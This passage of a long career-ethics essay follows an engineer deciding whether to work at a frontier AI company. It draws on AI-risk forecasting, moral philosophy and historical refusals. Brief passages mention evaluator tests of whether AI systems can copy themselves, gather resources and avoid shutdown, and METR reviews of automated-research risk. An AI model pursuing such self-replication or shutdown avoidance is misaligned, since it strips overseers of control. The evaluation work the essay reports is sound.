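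For eight weeks the two groups read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the typical worried participant spent 31. At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The median worried participant gave 25%. By the end, the sceptics' median had risen to 0.12% and the worried group's had fallen to 20%.

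The debate contributed little even to that small movement. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had started to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap.

The researchers asked participants for questions that would usually have an answer by 2030 and would change their forecasts the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would become more worried if an evaluator found this, and the worried group would be reassured if none had by 2030. The typical pair of opponents started 22.7 percentage points apart and could expect to be about 21.5 points apart once they knew the answer,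 a reduction of only about 5%.

An example from the study shows why even a good question usually changes an estimate so little. A worried participant starts at 25% and thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, her estimate falls to 6.2%, but if it doesn't, which she thinks is much more likely, her estimate rises only to 29.7%. The worried participants' best questions were also mostly about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that visibly seek power, so answering one group's questions would often do little to change the other group's views.

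METR's later finding about minimal rogue deployments is a step towards the evidence that the sceptics said would change their minds, but the models were still not capable enough for the finding to settle the question they had considered.

Most of the disagreement was about the longer term. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, with median estimates of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group. They differed over how long AI would take to move far beyond human ability, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median date given for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics. Their estimates of the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand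 years were much closer, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics, although this covered a wider range of harms than extinction.

Rosenberg and colleagues connect these differences to more basic assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps, while the worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The study's eight weeks may have been too short to change such assumptions, and its 22 participants are too few to represent everyone who holds them.

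The final estimates differ by a factor of about 170, but this matters less to the engineer than it seems, because her choice stays the same if d, b and A all shrink by the same factor. One participant in the study thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. The reasons behind the estimates matter more to the engineer. For instance, someone who expects society to respond well to danger has more reason to think that a company's warnings will have an effect.

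### Later evidence

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) is the journal version of this study, so the engineer shouldn't count it as a second experiment with the same result.

In a follow-up, the same institute checked some forecasts from an earlier tournament, held in 2022, against events. Experts and superforecasters had also failed to persuade each other much in that tournament. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute found in September 2025 that both groups had badly underestimated how fast AI would progress. The superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that AI systems went on to achieve. This is a reason to trust their short-term AI forecasts less than their records in other fields would suggest. It doesn't show which group is right about extinction, since an AI system can do well on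 a benchmark without being dangerous.

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, analyses arguments about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast and classifies their premises as definitional, factual, causal or moral. The engineer could sort her disagreements the same way to work out what to do about each. Whether training a model to follow instructions counts as safety work is partly a matter of definition, which she and Tomas can settle by agreeing on terms. How far behind rivals are is a factual question, which she can look up. Whether one company's restraint would slow the others is a causal question, and the evidence is indirect. Whether she may take part in something dangerous in order to improve it is a moral question that forecasts can't answer.

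### Eleven answers about capabilities work

For *Anonymous advice*, 80,000 Hours asked whether people should take roles that advance AI capabilities, which is closer to the engineer's own question. One of the 11 contributors wrote about GPT-4 as still to come, so the replies were written before its release in 2023.

Their answers range from near-refusal to mild encouragement. One contributor thought there was no plan for stopping very powerful AI from destroying the world, and told people not to work at all unless they were sure their work didn't contribute. Another called it "extremely irresponsible" to speed up AI so that the most safety-minded developers get there first. A third thought people in effective altruism worried too much about speeding up capabilities, because one engineer's effect is usually small and the benefits can easily outweigh it. On a rough count, four of the 11 were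 against such roles by default, five were open to them with precautions, and two thought it depended mainly on the kind of work.

The engineer can't infer what the field thinks from these proportions, because 80,000 Hours deliberately asked people with a range of views and half of them didn't answer. The reasons people gave are more useful, and most of the disagreement comes from the four issues in the table.

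| What divides them | Reason to take such a role | Reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The cost of earlier AI | Speeding up AI today costs little safety, and fewer developers may be competing when it matters most | Some alignment problems take years of work in sequence, and earlier AI uses up those years |
| One person's contribution | It is usually small compared with what the person learns and can influence | A few very able people produce much of the progress, and moving one of them to safety both slows AI and speeds up alignment |
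| The line between safety and capabilities | It is too blurred to guide decisions, and future safety ideas will come from fields that now look like capabilities | Promising safety work often advances capabilities, but capabilities work rarely helps safety except by accident |
| Influence inside a company | Insiders can change norms and build trust between companies | The company may change the insider first |

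The contributor who put most weight on trust thought the risk depends mainly on whether the first few companies to build very powerful AI can deal with one another honestly and agree on rules. In the contributor's view, working on capabilities at a large company would be justified if an employee, without deceiving anyone, made one company 1% less inclined to think that a rival would betray it. An improvement of 0.1% might be too small, and 10% would be more than enough. The contributor also thought that people who can't tell whether they are having this effect should stay out of capabilities research, which would probably exclude most junior engineers.

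Several contributors thought the label "capabilities" was little help in judging whether a project was good. The one who judged work by whether it removes a bottleneck also suggested asking whether it encourages others to invest, whether it makes new alignment research possible, and who will see the results. Others gave most weight to secrecy. The most pessimistic contributor wrote that "Closed is cooperating. Open is defecting", because published advances help every developer. But the secrecy that slows rivals also hides the company from outside critics, which makes it harder for an applicant to check what the company is doing.

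They disagreed about seniority too. One favoured junior roles for learning skills, but favoured roles for lobbying for safety inside the company only if they were very senior. Another thought any employee could be part of an organisation's "conscience" if they spent at least 95% of their time doing their job well, because colleagues listen to criticism from high performers. If the engineer expects to change the company from inside, she could consider which of these two people would think she could do it.

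These contributors were judging a type of role. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), experts graded individual companies, which is closer to rating employers. But they graded safety practices, and a company with poor practices may be where a good security engineer is most useful.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares started trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, yet "races to build it first". They also accuse the company of using its safety reputation to court investors, employees and the public, quietly weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for rules that serve its own interests. They conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" and call on people to reject its "reckless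 attempt to amass power".

About 430 people had signed by the following evening (Frank, 2026, *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*). Five days later, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) put the number above 1,000. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, several moral philosophers and a former prime minister of Nepal. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, signed alongside the founder of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

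That variety makes the statement more interesting than another letter from safety campaigners, who might all have taken their opinion from the same few people. But the signatories may have had incompatible reasons for signing. An accelerationist may fear that Anthropic will use regulation to shut out competitors, while PauseAI's founder may fear that it will build something nobody can control. Some signatories also have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a rival, and now runs another AI company, and Thomas Wolf's company, Hugging Face, distributes open models that compete with Anthropic's.

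The organiser's role matters as well. The Center for AI Safety wrote in its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), that it had "joined a rare coalition". Six days later, it wrote in its newsletter that it had led the statement. The coalition didn't form by itself, although somebody still had to persuade each prominent person to sign.

The engineer can check some of the accusations without counting signatures. Anthropic did drop its pledge to pause in February, but "quietly" is hard to defend because the company published the new policy and explained its reasons. The accusation about lobbying is harder to judge. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the blogger Mowshowitz discusses a leaked draft of a bill by Anthropic. He found it stronger than the proposal it was based on in some ways and weaker in others. He also thought it was not clearly better than no law, because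 it would have overridden so many state laws. This supports the view that Anthropic's lobbying can weaken regulation, but not that it does so for selfish reasons.

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, signed and then gave his own reasons in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted under his forum name, So8res (2026). He is unsure whether it is right to build a technology that threatens everyone because one expects to do it more safely than competitors. He is confident that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the situation that seems to make it necessary, and he thinks Anthropic doesn't. His example is a September television interview in which Dario Amodei was asked whether he believed AI could kill all humans and instead discussed whether Jacob Coxon had resigned over Anthropic in particular. Coxon disavowed Amodei's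 version almost immediately. The engineer learns much more from the post than from Soares's signature, because she can see which of the accusations he cares about and where he is unsure.

Ten days after the statement, Nolan wrote that Anthropic was "losing allies that helped make it". The training delay that Amodei announced on November 30 partly addresses the accusation of racing, but not the one about lobbying.

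A signature is evidence that a person was willing to be associated with a text somebody else wrote. It doesn't show whether the person investigated the company or agrees equally with every sentence, or how many others read the statement and declined to sign. Suppose the engineer thinks a campaign like this would have a 90% chance of attracting 1,000 signatures if Anthropic's success were bad for the world, and a 75% chance if it were good, since a famous company has many critics either way. If she started at 50%, the signatures should raise her estimate that its success is bad to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.75), or about 55%.

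The statement also concerns a different question from the engineer's. She needs to know whether a slightly stronger Anthropic would make the world safer, and somebody could sign the statement and still answer yes. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, and Anthony Aguirre, who runs it, both signed, although the institute's reviewers gave Anthropic the best overall grade of nine companies. This doesn't contradict the grade, because the best of nine companies may still be unsafe. Mowshowitz had made the same point in October. He thinks Anthropic looks very good to someone who believes the problems are hard but within reach of its methods, and that if the problems go well beyond those methods, the outlook is grim whoever is ahead.

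### Whose comments should she read?

An engineer who can't spend two years studying AI safety before applying for jobs has to rely on other people's judgment. One person on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested finding recent posts about an organisation on LessWrong, a site where people discuss AI risk at length, and reading the two or three top-voted comments on each. The person said that if the organisation was doing harm, the top commenters would often say so politely.

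Readers disliked this shortcut. One replied that LessWrong commenters are wrong about many things and that their votes show only what one bubble thinks. Most organisations have some groups who consider them excellent, some who consider them useless and some who consider them harmful, so finding one such group is very little evidence. The hard part is knowing which group to believe. When the person who had proposed the shortcut asked for a better one, another reader answered that critics didn't need to offer an alternative if the shortcut was no better than knowing nothing.

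A reader then said they thought some widely praised safety groups actually did harm. The proposer replied that applicants should therefore read comments by people like that reader, but applicants would already need to be able to recognise such people. The reader suggested looking at what people working in the field and the wider machine-learning community thought. Those two groups often disagree about whether AI is dangerous at all, and choosing between them requires the same judgement that the applicant wanted help with.

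The engineer can only partly escape this circularity. She can give more weight to people who were right about things that have since become clear, such as whether OpenAI would keep its promise of computing power, although being right once may be luck. She can also look for comments that contain a checkable fact, whatever their score. Two pieces of the proposer's advice survived the criticism. The first is that she can apply before doing her research and then research only the organisations that are interested in her, which leaves time to read whole posts. The second is that she should remember employers choose interviewers partly for their ability to persuade candidates, so "the critics are wrong, but we haven't explained why in public" is a poor answer.

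### When a hundred opinions count as three

Reading more comments from one bubble helps less than it seems to, because the people in it make the same mistakes. If n opinions are equally reliable and their errors have an average correlation of c, together they carry as much information as this number of independent opinions:

n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

The formula follows from splitting each person's error into a part everyone shares and a personal part. If the variance of one person's error is 1, the shared part contributes c and the personal part 1 − c. Averaging n opinions shrinks the personal part to (1 − c)/n, because personal errors tend to cancel out, but leaves the shared part at c. An average of m independent opinions would have an error variance of 1/m. Setting 1/m equal to c + (1 − c)/n and solving for m gives the formula.

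| Average correlation of errors (c) | 10 opinions count as | 100 opinions count as | 1,000 opinions count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

If the correlation between people's judgments is 0.3, a hundred people count as about three independent ones, and asking another 900 adds almost nothing. For a correlation of c, the equivalent number of independent people never exceeds 1/c, however many are asked.

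Nobody knows how high c, the measure of shared errors, is among people who work on AI safety. The forecasting study gives a reason to think it is well above zero, because one of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own members would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think the likelier explanation is that people treat a trusted person's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, not that they want to fit in. This is sensible, but it also spreads mistakes. People may also agree because they have all seen good evidence, so agreement doesn't prove that c is high.

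The formula applies to a poll better than to a petition. In a poll, the engineer hears from people on both sides and can average their answers. The statement about Anthropic lists only people who agreed with it, so she has no average to calculate, even if its varied signatories have a lower c than most groups.

She can lower c by choosing whom to ask. Suppose errors have a correlation of 0.3 within a group and none between groups. Ten people from the company then count as 2.7 independent opinions, while five from the company and five of its critics count as 4.5. In practice, some staff and critics trained together, read the same forums and worked for the same employers, so their errors will also be correlated and the gain will be smaller. A bank's security specialist who has never attended an AI safety conference might add more than a sixth critic would, at least on whether the company could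 stop someone from stealing its models.

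## Whether good results justify working for a harmful employer

Asking a wider range of people can improve an applicant's estimate of whether a company does good or harm. But two people who agree that it does harm can still disagree about whether someone is justified in working there if she would do more good than damage.

Suppose the safety researcher and the sales manager from the earlier example both now know that the company's success is bad for the world. By helping it succeed, each would add 4 units of risk, or 2 after allowing for what a replacement would do (r = 0.5). The researcher's work would remove 10 units, or 5 after the same correction. The sales manager's work would remove none, but he plans to give most of his pay to safety groups, and his donations would remove 5 units. This figure needs no correction because the next candidate would probably keep the money. Each could instead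 take another job that would remove 2 units. For both, joining the company would therefore remove 1 more unit of risk than taking the other job (5 − 2 − 2 = 1), so anyone who judges only by results should tell both to accept.

### George and the weapons laboratory

The philosopher Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism for and against*, imagined a chemist called George who can't find work and whose small children are suffering from the strain on the family. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the research will continue anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples who would push it along faster. The older chemist is making the offer partly because this man's zeal alarms him.

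A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much happiness they produce overall, should tell George to accept and should find the answer obvious. Williams thought that answer was wrong, though he allowed that results might sometimes justify a terrible act. In his companion case, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, and their captain offers to free nineteen if a visitor called Jim shoots one. Williams supposed that Jim probably should, but denied that this was obvious. He thought people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, as opposed to what others do, and that utilitarians leave this out.

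Williams used "integrity" to mean acting from the commitments around which a person has built his life. A utilitarian has to count George's opposition to weapons as one satisfaction among many, which George must give up whenever other people's plans tip the total against it. What George does with his life would then depend on how zealous the other chemist is. Williams called this demand "an attack on his integrity".

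Williams argued that George's distress expresses his belief that the work is wrong, so he is not merely being squeamish and protecting his own feelings at other people's expense. Only someone who already judges by results, Williams said, would treat the distress as just an unpleasant experience. The argument covers only people with a commitment like George's, so a chemist who had never minded weapons research would have no integrity-based reason to refuse the same job.

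### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Jonathan Glover examined the older chemist's excuse in a 1975 essay, which appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). He began with the weaker claim that one person's share of a harm is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred bandits each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. A week later they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice losing one bean, so each bandit concludes that he has harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that if a hundred such acts together cause a noticeable harm, each counts as a hundredth of it. By the same reasoning, an employee can't treat a tiny share of a company's harm as zero.

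It is harder to answer someone who makes no difference at all because a replacement would do the same work. Glover thought the common reply, "What if everyone did that?", didn't help. A full description of the scientist's act includes the fact that an equally good scientist would otherwise take the job, and asking what would happen if everyone did that, so described, gives the same answer as asking about his act alone. Ignoring what others will do can be disastrous. A country might disarm because the world would be better if every country did, and then be destroyed because it was the only one that did.

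Glover put more weight on side effects. A scientist who refuses the job can look for more useful research, which the person who takes the job instead might never have done. His refusal may make colleagues think less of weapons work, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he accepts and deliberately works slowly, he has to keep deceiving his employer, and the habit of deceit may spread to the rest of his life. But Glover admitted that side effects don't always favour refusing. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do more good by accepting.

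Glover also had doubts about refusing only to avoid doing wrong oneself, since other people may be harmed as a result. He thought people often admire the character of someone who refuses and wrongly infer that refusing was right. Against Williams, he argued that a person can overrule a moral feeling without losing his integrity. For example, someone revolted by animal experiments might consider their medical value and decide that his first reaction was excessive. This is a good reply about first reactions, but George's opposition to weapons seems to be a settled conviction.

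### MacAskill's case for controversial careers

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) argued that people who want to do good should often take a well-paid but "morally controversial" job and donate, rather than take a harmless job and donate less. His examples include petrochemicals, the arms industry and some financial trading. He excluded "reprehensible" careers, such as working as a hit man or a concentration camp guard.

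MacAskill's argument depends on what a replacement would do. If an altruistic engineer turns down a job at a petrochemical company, another engineer will take it and probably cause at least as many carbon dioxide emissions. If she takes the job herself, she makes nobody worse off, and the people who receive her donations gain. He compared her to Jim, whose victim would have died anyway.

A trader who speculates on wheat is a harder case, because her trades would hurt different people than her replacement's would. MacAskill thought the job could still be justified if she didn't intend the harm and either did less of it than her replacement would or did much more good than harm. He thought anyone who disagreed had to explain why people admire Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately made them inefficient, and used the profits to save 1,200 Jewish workers.

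MacAskill was willing to grant that Williams was right about George, but pointed out that many people have no deep moral commitment against a career in oil or finance. Others may have misunderstood their own commitment. For example, a campaigner who hates oil companies because of climate change might serve her deeper aim by working for one and funding the campaign with her salary. Friedrich Engels similarly worked for a capitalist firm, in a job he hated, to support Karl Marx.

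The petrochemical case works only if the engineer does no more harm than her replacement. But anyone who gets an offer is probably better at the job than the next candidate. In the example, the sales manager adds 2 units of risk that his replacement wouldn't have added, so he needs his donations to outweigh them.

The Uehiro Centre's 2015 blog post *If you want to do the most good* objects that replaceability sets no limit on what a person may do. If somebody equally able is willing to deal drugs or drop a nuclear bomb, an altruist could claim that he would do it less harmfully. MacAskill argued that a morally sensitive person couldn't bring himself to take a reprehensible job, and that taking one would discredit philanthropy. The post replies that people who commit terrible crimes often think well of themselves, and that the drug lord Pablo Escobar built houses and schools. It adds that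 a donor can easily count the lives he saves but not the harm his work does. The post sets aside MacAskill's other reasons, which don't depend on results, so it doesn't refute his whole position.

In a comment on the post, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell suggested a limit based on the difference between reprehensible jobs, which involve acts that are wrong in themselves, such as gross violations of people's rights, and controversial jobs, which do harm only indirectly, through a larger system. The post's author replied with the case of ten hitmen who each give the same victim a dose of poison too small to kill him. Together the doses are fatal, and the author thought all ten had done something reprehensible even though none of them was fully to blame.

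### Complicity

If all ten doses were necessary, each hitman did make a difference, because the victim would have survived without his dose. An eleventh hitman, whose dose wasn't needed, is a harder case. Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) explains why he is guilty too. Kutz argues that a person is accountable for what a group does if he intentionally takes part in it, whether or not his part changes the result. His best-known example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircrews took part that no single airman made a noticeable difference to the destruction. If only individual effects counted, none of them would be accountable for it.

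On this account, an employee shares responsibility for a harm if she knowingly does her part in the joint project that causes it, even if she doesn't want the harm. The sales manager is still responsible if another salesman would have closed the same deals, and his donations don't change what he took part in. The researcher also belongs to the company, although her part is to make its project less dangerous. If no catastrophe happens, they share responsibility for exposing people to the risk of one.

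Complicity doesn't settle whether either should refuse. Schindler took part in the Nazi war effort, and most people think he was right to. But on Kutz's account, someone who joins shares responsibility for the company's conduct and has to be able to justify her part to the people the company endangers.

### 80,000 Hours' guidance

MacAskill later helped to write 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, which is more cautious than his paper. Its default advice is not to take a job that directly causes significant harm, even for the greater good, because such a job may violate people's rights. It may also do hidden harm, for example to the person's character or to the reputation of a movement she belongs to. People tend to overestimate the benefits, especially when they stand to gain personally, and a harmless job that is almost as good is often available. Finally, even someone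 convinced of consequentialism, the view that only results matter, should allow for being wrong, since fewer than a quarter of the 931 philosophers in one survey accepted or leaned towards it.

The guidance turns this into a rough test:

1. If the harms, including hidden ones, exceed the benefits, decline.
2. If the benefits are very likely at least 100 times the harms, the job is probably permissible. People who care mainly about results might accept 10 times, and people who put more weight on moral rules might require 1,000.
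3. If the benefits exceed the harms by less than that, ask whether the harm is a means to the good result, whether the people harmed have not consented, and whether the arrangement is exploitative or unjust. If the answer to any of these is yes, it is probably best to decline.

The researcher and the sales manager each do 5 units of good and 2 of harm, a ratio of only 2.5. To reach a ratio of 100, each would have to do 200 units of good. Whether their jobs are justified therefore depends on the third step. There, the guidance allows a ratio of between 2 and 5 when the harm is a side effect, as it arguably is for both of them. But it also counts against them that nobody has asked the eight billion people exposed to the risk for their consent.

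For jobs at AI companies, the guidance refers to the review described earlier, which supports safety roles and so favours the researcher. In that review, 80,000 Hours also sees a strong common-sense case against doing work that a person believes is harmful overall, even if somebody else would do it anyway, which counts against the sales manager. 80,000 Hours admits in a note that it has no "fully general or final guidance" on when a person may do some harm to do more good.

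80,000 Hours is firmer about particular acts. It rules out fraud, covering up unethical behaviour by someone who does important work, and withholding important negative information to make a stronger pitch for a charity or an idea. By the same standard, a sales manager shouldn't hide a model's known dangers from a customer, no matter how much of his commission he donates.

### If many people reason alike

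So far each applicant has treated everyone else's decision as fixed. Some decision theorists think this is a mistake when other people reason in the same way. Suppose two people who think exactly alike must decide, in separate rooms, whether to accept the same kind of job. Neither can influence the other, but each can be sure that the other will choose as she does. Each should therefore compare a world where both accept with one where both refuse.

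Perhaps 200 people who worry about AI get offers like the sales manager's and reason about them as he does. If he alone declines, the next candidate does half of what he would have done. If all 200 decline, the company runs short of good candidates, and r might fall to 0.1. Each person who joined would then add 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 units of risk instead of 2. Each person's donations remove 5 units, so joining would be worth 5 − 3.6 = 1.4 units, which is less than the alternative. All 200 should therefore decline, even though the calculation for any one of them alone favors accepting.

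The same change strengthens the researcher's case. If 200 researchers reason alike and r falls to 0.1, joining is worth 0.9 × (10 − 4) = 5.4 units to each, compared with 2 for the alternative. Being harder to replace increases both the good and the harm she does, but it increases only the harm he does, because nobody else would have made his donations in either case. Her result assumes that the 200 researchers don't duplicate one another's work. If their average output fell below about 6.2 units, they should decline too.

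Many philosophers reject this argument because one person's choice doesn't cause the others'. Those who accept it still need to know how similarly the others reason. If only five of the 200 really reason as the sales manager does, r stays close to 0.5 and the original calculation stands. The argument also avoids Glover's problem of the country that disarms alone, because it applies only to people whose choices correlate with the decision-maker's, and hostile countries would not follow.

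In footnotes to his essay about joining Anthropic, Carlsmith writes that good results from working at a harmful institution don't settle whether the work is permissible, or whether it fits a decision theory that accounts for the relevant correlations. He also mentions the related idea of following the policy a person would have chosen before knowing her own circumstances. He doesn't work through the argument, but relies on a fairly strong intuition that at least some of the people he knows at AI companies are right to be there. If that intuition is reliable, a ban on working for any harmful organisation is too broad, but the intuition doesn't show which jobs are acceptable.

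### Where the verdicts differ

| Basis for judging | Safety researcher | Sales manager |
|---|---|---|
| Results of one hire | Join | Join |
| Integrity | Join, unless she is committed to having no part in building such systems | Decline if preventing a catastrophe is central to his life, because his daily work would go against it |
| Side effects | Decline if her example would do more than 1 unit of harm, which is more likely if she is well known | The same test, though fewer people would probably follow his example |
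| Replaceability and donations | Join | Join, if he really donates |
| Complicity | She shares responsibility for the company's harm, but her part is to reduce it | He shares responsibility, and his donations don't remove it |
| Guidance on harmful jobs | Probably join | Probably decline |
| Similar decision-makers | Join, unless the researchers duplicate one another's work | Decline, if enough people reason as he does |

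The sales manager's job is easier to justify by MacAskill's reasoning than by the other views, because a catastrophe would affect everyone. The people he endangers are the same people his donations protect, so if he lowers the total risk, he leaves nobody worse off. But this depends on his estimate of what the donations achieve. If they remove only 1 unit of risk instead of 5, he has made everyone less safe.

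The sales manager may be able to avoid the problem. At the frontier company he removes 3 units of risk overall. If he could sell harmless software and still donate more than 60% as much, he would remove more than 3 units without adding any. The example assumed that his best alternative would remove only 2 units, but someone who can sell almost any software can probably find a better one. The researcher has fewer alternatives if her project needs the company's unreleased models.

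## Joining on conditions, objecting and leaving

A job that was the right choice when the researcher joined can become the wrong one later. The company may drop a safety promise, her project may turn into a product, or a better job may open at an evaluator. She therefore has to keep deciding whether to stay, and whether she would really leave affects whether she should join at all.

The earlier formula put the value of her job at 4p − 1 units, where p is the probability that the company's success is good for the world. At a p of 20%, the job is worth −0.2 units, so she should decline. But suppose its value is spread evenly over four years, and she would learn after one year inside whether the company's success is good for the world. The first year is worth −0.05 units. If she learns that it is good, which has a 20% chance, the other three years are worth 2.25 units. Otherwise, she can go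 back to her alternative and lose nothing more. The job is then worth 0.2 × 2.25 − 0.05 = 0.4 units, so she should accept.

But if she stays on after bad news, those three years subtract 0.75 units. To break even, she needs at least a one in three chance of leaving when she should. A year inside will rarely settle the question so completely, and her pay and friendships will give her reasons to stay.

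### Writing leaving conditions

A leaving condition is an event, written down in advance, that would make an employee object, change role or resign. The best time to write one is before she starts the job, when she has no shares to lose or colleagues to disappoint.

The event has to be something she can observe, such as the company releasing a model before its outside evaluators have finished testing it. "The company stops taking safety seriously" is too vague because it will never happen on a particular day. The condition should also state what she will do and how soon.

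She needs to set a date for review, because a slow change may never prompt a review. If her shares vest once a year, the best date is just after they vest. In the earlier example, $300,000 of the engineer's shares vested each year. A review a month before vesting would probably end in a decision to wait.

Someone outside the company who has no stake in the answer should keep a copy of the engineer's conditions and ask her about them on the agreed date. She may not be allowed to describe what happened at work, so each condition should be one she can report on with a yes or no.

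Finally, she needs enough savings to act. If she spends $8,000 a month and might need nine months to find another job, she needs $72,000, plus any legal fees. She may need more if her contract stops her from joining a competitor for a time. California does not enforce most such clauses, but many other places do.

The engineer might write these three conditions before joining the frontier company:

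1. If the company releases a model, or uses it widely inside, after the model has crossed a danger threshold and before the promised safeguards are ready, I will object in writing within a week. I will resign within three months unless the company fixes this.
2. If more than half of the projects my team finishes in six months mainly improve products, I will ask for a transfer. I will leave if I haven't moved three months later.
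3. If the company stops its outside evaluators from publishing their conclusions about risk, I will object in writing. I will resign at my next review if they still can't publish.

The company could avoid triggering the first condition by denying that the model had crossed the threshold, which can be hard to settle. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. An employee with this condition would not have known whether to act. The company could also rewrite the threshold, as Anthropic did in February. The engineer can keep the version that applied when she joined, and decide now that she will object in writing, but not resign, if an outside evaluator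 finds it plausible that the model has crossed it.

The second condition depends on how people label projects. Her manager could call every improvement in following instructions "alignment", and by then she might agree. A better test is where the results went, and she should apply it before she accepts the job. She and her friend Tomas examined the team's last ten projects and found that six had improved the product, so the condition would have been met before she arrived.

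A company can satisfy the third condition and still keep most of the evidence from the public. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a good reason to redact, but readers can't check whether it explains every deletion. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. The engineer could therefore tighten her condition to cover any evaluator that loses that right.

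She can evade all three conditions more easily than the company can, by deciding once one is met that the case is exceptional. To guard against this, she could change conditions only at a scheduled review with the outside person present, and never change one that has just been met. But a rigid rule could also make her leave at the worst moment, because a model that has crossed a danger threshold may be what a safety researcher is there to work on. The first condition therefore starts with an objection and gives the company three months.

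### Scientists and engineers who refused

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos in early 1944 because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb and thought only a rival bomb could deter its use. Late that year he learned that the Germans had abandoned their effort. He no longer had a reason to be there, so he asked to leave, and he departed on Christmas Eve. Accounts of the project usually name him as the only scientist who left for reasons of conscience.

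In his 1985 essay *Leaving the bomb project*, Rotblat recalled why colleagues who had joined for the same reason as he did stayed on. Some wanted to find out whether the bomb would work, others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He had agreed not to tell them why he was going, so his departure could not persuade anyone. The project tested a bomb less than seven months after he left. His influence came later, when he helped found the Pugwash conferences, which brought Western and Soviet scientists together to discuss nuclear weapons. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

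In 1985 physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began circulating a pledge to neither seek nor accept money from the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's programme to build a shield against nuclear missiles. By the following spring about 6,500 academic scientists and engineers had signed, including more than half of the faculty at the 20 leading physics departments. They argued that the shield would not work and would speed up the arms race.

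Officials still received far more research proposals than they could fund, so the boycott did not leave the programme short of researchers. It did make it harder to claim that scientists supported the missile shield. Congress regularly gave the programme less than Reagan asked for, and the Clinton administration ended it in 1993, but by then the Soviet Union had collapsed and the technology had disappointed. In 1987 an American Physical Society panel also concluded that it would take at least another decade of research to know whether laser and particle-beam weapons could defend against missiles. The panel was influential because it had access to secret data, which the boycotters had given up.

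Google employees had a narrower aim in 2018, when they objected to the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. In April, more than 3,000 of them signed a letter asking Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build "warfare technology". About a dozen resigned. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

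This is the clearest success of the three. The staff asked their own employer for one specific thing that required little sacrifice, when it would have struggled to replace them. But other contractors, including Palantir, continued the work, and Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025. The dispute later returned. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* describes nearly a thousand people at the two companies asking their employers to resist military pressure for looser restrictions, after the Pentagon penalised Anthropic for refusing.

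### OpenAI's staff against its board

The strongest use of employee power at a frontier company so far was in support of a chief executive. On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive and a fellow director, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid". The board controlled a nonprofit and had a duty to OpenAI's mission rather than to investors, so it was using the power that was supposed to make OpenAI safer than an ordinary company.

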